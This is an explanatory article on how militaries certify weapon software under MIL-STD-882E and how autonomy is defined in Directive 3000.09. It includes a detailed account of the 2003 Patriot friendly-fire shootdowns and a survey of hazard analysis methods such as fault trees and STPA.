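# Military software safety certification and the assurance of autonomous systems

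## How militaries certify weapon software

Software safety certification is how an armed force decides whether the software in a weapon is safe enough to use. Engineers look for ways the weapon could accidentally kill or injure people, change the design to make those accidents rarer or less severe, and gather evidence that the changes work. A named official then accepts the remaining risk. In the United States, the process follows the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, which applies to hardware and software in any kind of defence system.

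The certification method dates from when programmers wrote all of a weapon's software line by line. Some weapons now contain software that learns its behaviour from data, and some can select and attack a target with no operator involved. A weapon can have either feature without the other, and each complicates a different part of certification.

### Mishaps, hazards and risk

A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. If an air defence missile destroys a friendly aircraft, the shootdown is the mishap. The hazard existed before the launch, when the weapon's computer had marked the aircraft as hostile and nothing prevented the missile from firing. A hazard can exist for years before a mishap occurs, which gives engineers time to find and remove it.

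Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its likelihood. Under MIL-STD-882E, a catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal mishaps are less severe but cause injuries that make people miss work, while negligible ones do not. The scale has no step above catastrophic, so the death of one pilot and the loss of an airliner with 300 passengers get the same severity rating.

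Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The standard's matrix turns each pair of ratings into a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
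| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium risk for as long as it exists. A separate level, "eliminated", covers hazards that designers have removed altogether; training, doctrine and warnings cannot move a hazard to this level.

The probability of a mishap can be much higher for a whole fleet than for one weapon. Suppose an army buys 200 units of a weapon, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a fatal mishap during its life. If the units fail independently, the chance of at least one fatal mishap is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. For this reason, the standard defines its probability levels for both individual items and fleets, and each program must write down the numbers it uses.

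The matrix suits software poorly because software does not wear out, so engineers cannot measure a wear rate as they can on thousands of similar mechanical parts. A software fault is either present or absent, and the only chance involved is whether the weapon meets a situation that triggers it. Most weapon software is also unique to its weapon, so engineers have no failure history to consult. MIL-STD-882E therefore drops failure probability for software. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over the hazard and combine that rating with the hazard's severity to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs.

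### The example battery

A fictional army air defence battery illustrates the procedure. The short-range battery has a radar, a command vehicle and a launcher, and it protects an airfield against missiles and drones. Its radar software keeps a track for each object it detects, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Other software sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, coded radio signals that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A neural network uses the track's speed, height, course and radar return, along with any IFF reply, to label the track friendly, civilian or hostile. When the label is hostile, the console prompts the operator for permission to fire. The battery fires only if the operator approves within ten seconds.

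The mishap that worries the battery's designers most is fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake.

The IFF software and the neural network both count as software under MIL-STD-882E, which defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, but they are developed differently. A programmer writing the labelling function by hand would turn requirements into rules, such as one that labels anything descending steeply above a certain speed as a missile. A second engineer could read that rule, trace it back to its requirement, and test the software just above and just below the threshold.

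To build the network, engineers instead collect many recorded tracks whose true identities they know. A training program repeatedly runs the recordings through the network, and after each pass it adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, to bring its labels closer to the correct ones. The result is a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Engineers cannot find a rule for identifying missiles by reading its code or its numbers. If the recordings contained few helicopters, engineers have to test the network on helicopters to find out how it treats them.

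A programmer can correct one faulty threshold without changing the other rules, but retraining a network to fix one kind of label can change others that were correct. Developers normally freeze the network's learned numbers before they hand a weapon over, so the network does not keep learning in the field and gives the same label whenever it receives the same input.

### Correct software in an unsafe weapon

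Software can work exactly as specified and still be unsafe, though people who come to the subject from ordinary software tend to equate safety with the absence of bugs. Suppose the specification for the invented battery tells programmers to remove a track's friendly label after three unanswered IFF queries. They build this, and the software passes every test. Then the transponder on a friendly helicopter fails, the replies stop, and the console shows an unidentified aircraft flying low towards the airfield. The crew may shoot down the helicopter even though the software has followed its specification.

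Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks that software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification fits the real use. The helicopter case passes verification but fails validation. The opposite also occurs. A console that freezes twice a day and fails to fire will not shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it is unreliable and may get its own crew killed by letting a missile through.

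With a learned component, the gap can arise within the specification. Suppose the contract for the invented battery requires a network that labels 97 percent of test tracks correctly. A network can meet that specification and still mislabel three tracks in a hundred, and the specification doesn't limit which ones. The errors could be scattered harmlessly among distant drones, or they could all involve one type of allied helicopter.

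### The eight steps of MIL-STD-882E

The standard divides the work into eight steps, which teams usually take in order, going back when a later step turns up something new.

First, the program manager (the government official in charge of developing the weapon) and the contractor write a plan that states how they will handle hazards, which safety requirements apply, and who has the authority to accept risk. They also set up a hazard tracking system that both the government and the contractor can access. The entry for each hazard lists the mishaps it could cause, its initial and target risk levels, the measures chosen to address it, the evidence that those measures work, and eventually the acceptance of any remaining risk.

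In the second step, engineers search for hazards. They must cover the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the weapon, and its operating environment, and they draw on mishap records from similar older systems. In the third step, they rate each hazard with the matrix. For the hypothetical battery, "network labels a friendly aircraft hostile" would have catastrophic severity. If the team judged the resulting mishap's probability remote, the entry would read 1D, a serious risk.

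The fourth step is to list possible remedies, and here the standard gives an order of preference:

1. Choose a design in which the hazard does not arise.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the chain of events.
4. Add a warning device.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For the battery, an interlock that blocks any launch at a track inside a friendly air corridor belongs to the third group, and an alarm tone on the console belongs to the fourth. The operator's ten-second decision depends mostly on procedure and training, the group at the bottom of the list. The standard advises against relying on that group alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

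The team then chooses remedies, weighing effectiveness against cost and feasibility, and builds them in (step five). It checks that each one is in place and that it works, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection (step six). These checks are separate because a correctly installed interlock may still do little to reduce the risk, for example if pilots under fire leave the corridor.

Step seven is risk acceptance, in which a named official formally decides to field the system with its remaining risk. This must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard, including test crews. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also formally agree. In step eight, which lasts until disposal, the program office keeps the hazard records up to date as software, missions and users change. If experience shows a risk to be higher than the official believed, someone must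 accept it again at the new level.

The amount of safety analysis required depends on the contract. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, the contractor must follow only the standard's definitions and general requirements. Detailed tasks, such as a functional hazard analysis or a hazard analysis of several systems working together, apply only if the contract specifies each one. Two weapons can therefore both comply with the standard after very different amounts of work.

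### The edition in force

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed it as active and most current in mid-2026, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement issued on 1 May 2026 also refers to 882E.

Change 1 dealt with harm to civilians. The 2012 foreword had referred to protecting "personnel" from accidental death. A Pentagon action plan on civilian harm then called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. The main edits described in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) add civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that a program may have to meet, and none of them concerns AI. A speaker at the National Defense Industrial Association's conference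 in October 2023 noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and that a revision was under way.

That revision has moved slowly. US agencies must use outside standards where that is practical, so the working group first looked for a replacement. Of the 31 candidates it found, only one, from the engineering society SAE International, seemed viable. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before exposing people to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. A revision F, with a revision G to follow, still needed a recommendation from the working group and approval from the council above it.

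There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued revision F of MIL-STD-882, so engineers cannot use it for guidance on AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that use AI and requires their designers to follow MIL-STD-882E for system safety. That version has no guidance on learned components.

### Who reviews the work

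Each US service has its own reviewers. Navy programs go before the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which the service created after a rocket accidentally fired on the deck of the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 sailors. The board examines hazard analyses and test evidence at several points in a program, and a panel of specialists reviews the software evidence for it. By 2021, the organisation that runs the board was looking into policy specific to AI functions, according to *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021).

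Army equipment needs a materiel release, a decision that it is safe, suitable and supportable, before units receive it. The hypothetical battery would need one. The Army can attach conditions to a release, and it has an urgent process for equipment that commanders want before the usual evidence is complete. Aircraft, including drones, need approval from an airworthiness authority, which assesses whether they can take off, fly and land safely within set limits, so an approved drone could still attack the wrong vehicle.

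In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 requires the contractor to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An American contractor can meet much of its burden by showing that it has carried out the tasks in its contract, while a British one has to explain why the results mean the weapon is safe. The British approach gives contractors more freedom to use unfamiliar kinds of evidence about a learned component, but it also makes it easier for a well-written argument to succeed on weak evidence.

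In the United States, reviewers of counter-drone weapons are also under new time pressure. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a Pentagon task force. There is some basis for this, since an airfield without defences is also dangerous and the goal under MIL-STD-882E is acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. But the standard's matrix rates only the harm that a system might do. If officials record the risk of waiting separately, nobody has to compare it with that harm, and delay is much easier to measure than the chance of fratricide.

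### Degrees of autonomy

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive uses the word "automated" but doesn't define it in its glossary. Engineers commonly use the word for a machine that carries out a fixed procedure, such as reloading a gun.

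None of these definitions mentions AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars as early as the early 1990s and was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Conversely, a semi-autonomous weapon may use a great deal of AI to find, identify and rank targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage.

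The boundary is unclear in places. Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class, such as one model of tank. The directive does not settle what happens when the formation scatters. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then find and attack them one by one under the original order. A weapon's category also depends as much on its intended use as on its capabilities. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

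The hypothetical battery is semi-autonomous because the operator approves every target. If its commander could switch it to a mode in which it fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, even with the same radar, missiles and neural network. If it fired only at drones and missiles attacking the airfield, it would be exempt from the senior Pentagon review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

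These definitions may not last. The January 2023 text replaced the first version of the directive, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle, and argues for a broader definition that would treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the operator's say over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is not clear whether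 the Pentagon has issued a new text.

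## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system marked two friendly aircraft as hostile and shot them down, killing three allied airmen. This is the hazard that most worries the designers of the invented battery. Patriot shot down a British Tornado in the first days of the war and a US Navy F/A-18 eleven days later. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. Patriot identified its targets by criteria that engineers had programmed, so these mishaps show how conventional software can fail.

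### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a crew, and several launchers. The computer calculates the height, speed and path of each object the radar tracks and uses them to classify it. The categories include aircraft; tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets that arc towards a target on the ground; and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. The system also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, and a missing reply makes it more likely to classify the object as a hostile missile. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen.

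In Iraq, a target's category determined whether a crew could fire. Patriot's job there was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft. The crews believed they were firing at missiles because the software had labelled both targets that way, so an order never to fire at aircraft would not have saved either jet.

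Patriot could engage targets in semi-automatic mode, in which it fired only if an operator authorised the engagement, or in automatic mode, in which it fired unless an operator stopped it. In the Pentagon's present terms, it was a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the second. Crews needed automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for people to work through each step. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the engagement.

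### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, also gives the time as 11:48 p.m. on 22 March, which is why accounts of the shootdown use both dates. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

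The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado started its descent, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

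The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, which would explain why the crew noticed nothing wrong when they checked their switches. Ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode, before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

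The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was fighting largely on its own. Directive 3000.09 uses the word differently, to refer to whether a person or a machine selects the target.

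The board also criticised the very broad classification criteria, which engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Crews had also trained to recognise generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Planners had written the return procedures for aircraft without considering where the Patriots were or how far they could fire. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, although Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* relayed a report that it had missed a zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

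### The F-16

On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates the incident to 25 March, but also places it nine days before the F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April, which would make the date 24 March.

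According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and the system misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. Automatic mode depends on an operator to stop a mistaken engagement, but by this account nobody was at the console.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS that its screens had sometimes shown ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes shown friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Riggs once saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. An Army report quoted by CBS describes the same false missile tracks at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The computers usually corrected these errors on their own, which may have made them easier to tolerate.

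The Air Force said the F-16 pilot had not known that the radar was American. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes another F-16 pilot, who was unapologetic and said that Patriots had regularly locked on to the pilots and now had one fewer radar to do it with. Patriot's errors thus endangered its own crews by giving pilots who expected friendly radars to target them a reason to shoot first.

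### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk on 2 April when two Patriot missiles destroyed his jet near Karbala, in central Iraq. White had seen the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but died within seconds.

By then, Hawley writes, commanders had responded to the Tornado shootdown by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode without firing, and commanders would get a second look at a target before anyone made a launcher ready.

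Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the crews elsewhere more confident that they were tracking a missile.

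According to the Post, the command centre then ordered a launch. But the summary's wording, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. This fits Hawley's account, in which the officer directing the battle gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. A procedure meant to give people more control had made an order to get ready equivalent to an order to fire. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

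Published accounts disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command's summary does not explain the misidentification. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The interceptors' own seekers found no missile where the track led and homed on the F/A-18 instead. The research organisation CNA (2018) reports that Patriot had been tracking the two aircraft as unknown and then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile. An E-3C early warning aircraft was reporting both jets as friendly, but Patriot had not matched its tracks to the E-3C's.

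The remedy depends on which account is right. If Patriot misclassified a real aircraft, comparing its track with the E-3C's could have exposed the error. If the track was false, the E-3C might have had no corresponding track to compare, and even a perfect IFF reply from White's jet might not have removed the false one. The same source of interference could also have misled both batteries, in which case their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile.

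Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed an explanation similar to Hawley's in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, generating false targets that the computers then associated with real aircraft. He also suspected a fault in the interceptors' homing, because they had changed course sharply to reach the jets. Postol inferred this from outside the program, while Hawley later studied the shootdowns for the Army, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

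### The three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the public summary of January 2005 lists three shortfalls.

The first was IFF, where Mode 4 "performed very poorly". With so many aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare failure could lead to fratricide. The task force wanted Mode 4 fixed and safe return corridors added, so that batteries could use a friendly aircraft's route to help identify it if its transponder failed. CNA notes that planners had set up no such corridors for the F/A-18s.

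The second was a lack of shared awareness between Patriot, early warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air defence ships. The task force found that the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on which tracks were the same object. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Coordination among allies has remained difficult. A retired US general made the same point in *US F-15 Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait, All Pilots Safe* (2026), after US F-15s came down over Kuwait in March 2026 in what Central Command indicated was friendly fire.

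The third shortfall was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software". The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to match. The task force expected future wars to be harder because Patriot might have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time.

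### Warnings before the war

Tests had shown the danger of fratricide for a decade. In August 1993, the military tested Patriot and other air defences in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. A 1996 National Research Council report, quoted by UPI (2003), called the results "disturbing" and found "unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide when fighters and ground-based missiles shared airspace. Coyle had officially reported in 1995 that the services' weapons used different message formats, terminology and methods for matching tracks.

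The military confirmed to CBS that Patriots with simulated missiles had the same friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a battery would have destroyed a whole formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. The exercises used real aircraft and crews, so they were closer to combat than a computer simulation.

The Army knew about the identification problem too. Its lessons-learned centre noted in a briefing, which Government Executive described a few months after the invasion, that the share of aircraft the military could positively identify had remained too low in past exercises and tests in the region. Transponders had jammed when they received too many queries at once. The centre also found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

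The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Coyle told CBS that the program put hitting targets first and gave friendly fire less money and attention. His explanation is plausible, since a missed target is obvious on a test range, while a simulated fratricide harms nobody. The current version of MIL-STD-882 requires that a known hazard of this kind either be remedied or have its risk accepted by a named official. The public summaries from the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry do not mention anyone making that decision.

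Hawley had also warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

### Software, equipment or crew

British and American investigators shared their evidence on the Tornado but described the cause differently. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing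 doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF.

The British list is more useful for preventing another shootdown. The transponder fault may have been necessary for this one, but transponders will sometimes fail, and a safe air defence system has to allow for that. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, later extended this approach by applying an accident model designed to identify missing controls throughout an organisation.

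Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed Patriot performed as designed. Coyle thought the software was plainly the weak point. In the Tornado shootdown, both could be right, because the computer applied the criteria engineers had given it, and those criteria did not fit the war in Iraq. This is a failure of validation, like the fictional battery's rule about unanswered IFF queries. The false missile tracks are different, because a radar that reports nonexistent missiles does neither what its users need nor what anyone would knowingly specify.

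The crew's responsibility was most disputed in the F/A-18 case. CNA lists several errors of human judgement, including that the operator ordered the launchers to operate without examining the track. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer who gave the order, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures but decided against disciplinary action.

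### The missiles Patriot stopped

Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine successes out of nine and states that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives".

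Claims about Patriot's successes called for caution. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon employees that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles, but a congressional investigation later credited the system with no more than four of 47. The evidence from 2003 is better because other sensors observed the eight confirmed engagements. The Iraqi missiles in 2003 were easier to hit in some ways, since they were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight, but their short range and the fear of chemical warheads made the crews' task harder.

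Two of the 11 targets that Patriots fired at were allied aircraft. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every launch now needed specific approval, and there is often no time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley concludes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the restriction did no harm in that war, but it could have led to many deaths against an enemy with more missiles.

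The Army later gave battalion command posts satellite radios and changed the software to identify objects and match tracks better. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### The assumptions behind the design

A Raytheon engineer once told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to begin, Safeguard mostly ran the battle itself. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, because almost anything coming from the direction it defended against would be a warhead, and missing one could destroy a city. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

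When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to defend against ballistic missiles, which required automatic mode, and its apparent success made the Army more willing to rely on the mode. By 2003, crews were using a mode suited to mass missile attack in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, by the Defense Science Board's count. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close to other radars. If Postol's theory is correct, adding batteries to protect more troops also made false tracks more likely.

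Several of Patriot's weaknesses were tolerable only if another part of the system compensated for them. Broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles are less dangerous when friendly aircraft reliably answer IFF queries. A battery can cope with unreliable IFF if headquarters can tell it which aircraft are nearby, which also gives the crew some basis for questioning the computer. The battery that shot down the Tornado received no IFF reply, had no Mode 1 codes, and had only a relayed link to headquarters. Its crew had a minute to decide and little information beyond the symbol on the screen.

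## Finding hazards before fielding

Several weaknesses combined to cause the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the Army needed to find them before the war. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that prevent them. Engineers have several methods, each with a different starting point.

### Functions and parts

Functional hazard analysis usually comes first, because engineers can begin it before anyone has designed the parts. They list the weapon's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed, ran at the wrong moment or gave a wrong result. They then rate the severity of the worst mishap that could follow and, if software performs the function, how much control the software has.

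In the invented air defence battery, one function labels tracks. If the network labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the operator may shoot it down. If it labels a missile friendly, the console never prompts the operator, and the missile reaches the airfield. Both errors could kill people, so both are catastrophic. A function that stores old tracks for training could fail without hurting anyone. The team can use this analysis to decide where to concentrate, but not to learn why a function would go wrong.

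In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part of a weapon in turn, list the ways it can fail, and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the weapon. For example, a weak radar receiver in the battery might detect drones later, leaving the operator less time. FMEA is well suited to faults like the suspected power failure in the Tornado's transponder. But engineers using it consider failures one at a time, and they don't examine hazards from parts that work as designed.

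### Fault trees and the software problem

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, called the top event, and branches down to the failures that could cause it. Failures joined by an AND gate must all happen to cause the event above them, while any one of the failures joined by an OR gate is enough. If the failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate with two inputs the probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is close to p₁ + p₂ when both are small.

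This works well for valves and relays, whose failure rates engineers can measure, but they have no such rate for software. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) quotes a joint US military handbook that tells engineers to set the probability of a software error to 1, which assumes that the software always fails, unless they have analysis to support a lower figure.

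Suppose the fictional battery has an interlock that blocks launches at tracks inside a friendly air corridor. For the battery to fire at a friendly aircraft there, the network must label the aircraft hostile, the operator must approve the launch, and the interlock must fail. Smith's nominal probabilities are one in 1,000 for an operator error and one in 10,000 for a hardware failure. With the probability of software failure set to 1, the probability of all three is 1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or one in ten million.

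The assumption makes the calculated safety depend entirely on the operator and the interlock, so it is less pessimistic than it sounds. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the operator's errors are independent of the network's. An operator who has ten seconds and little information beyond the label will probably approve. If operators approve 90 percent of false hostile labels, the probability rises by a factor of 900 to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. Outside the corridor, where the interlock does nothing, it is 0.9.

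Assuming a lower probability of software failure can make a weapon look safer than it is. Smith modelled a fictitious launcher with about a one-in-a-million chance of inadvertent launch if its software always failed. Reducing the software's failure probability to 0.1 cut the chance of a launch to about four in a trillion, some 270,000 times lower. A drop that large implies that the model multiplies the probabilities of at least five software failures as if they were independent. Failures in one weapon's software often share a cause, such as a wrong requirement, so the real improvement could be far smaller.

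A learned component's measured error rate can understate the risk to a particular type of aircraft. If the battery's network mislabels 3 percent of test tracks, an engineer might enter 0.03 in the tree. But if the network always mislabels one type of allied helicopter, the correct probability for that helicopter is 1.

Software can cause an accident without failing, a deeper problem that better numbers would not solve. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The software was designed to substitute a better-positioned missile when the path was blocked, and it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about the feature. An FMEA would have had no broken part to list, and a fault tree would have included the event only if the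 analysts had already thought of it.

Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods assume that parts act independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback, which suited simpler machines. According to a 2018 presentation published by INCOSE, a systems engineering society, FMEA covers both harmless and dangerous failures, and fault trees cover dangerous ones, but neither covers a weapon that is reliable but unsafe. The battery's rule about unanswered IFF queries is a hazard of this last kind.

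### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe behaviour as well as broken parts. Engineers begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard has to describe the whole system. A vehicle getting too close to something is a hazard, for example, while brake failure is one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

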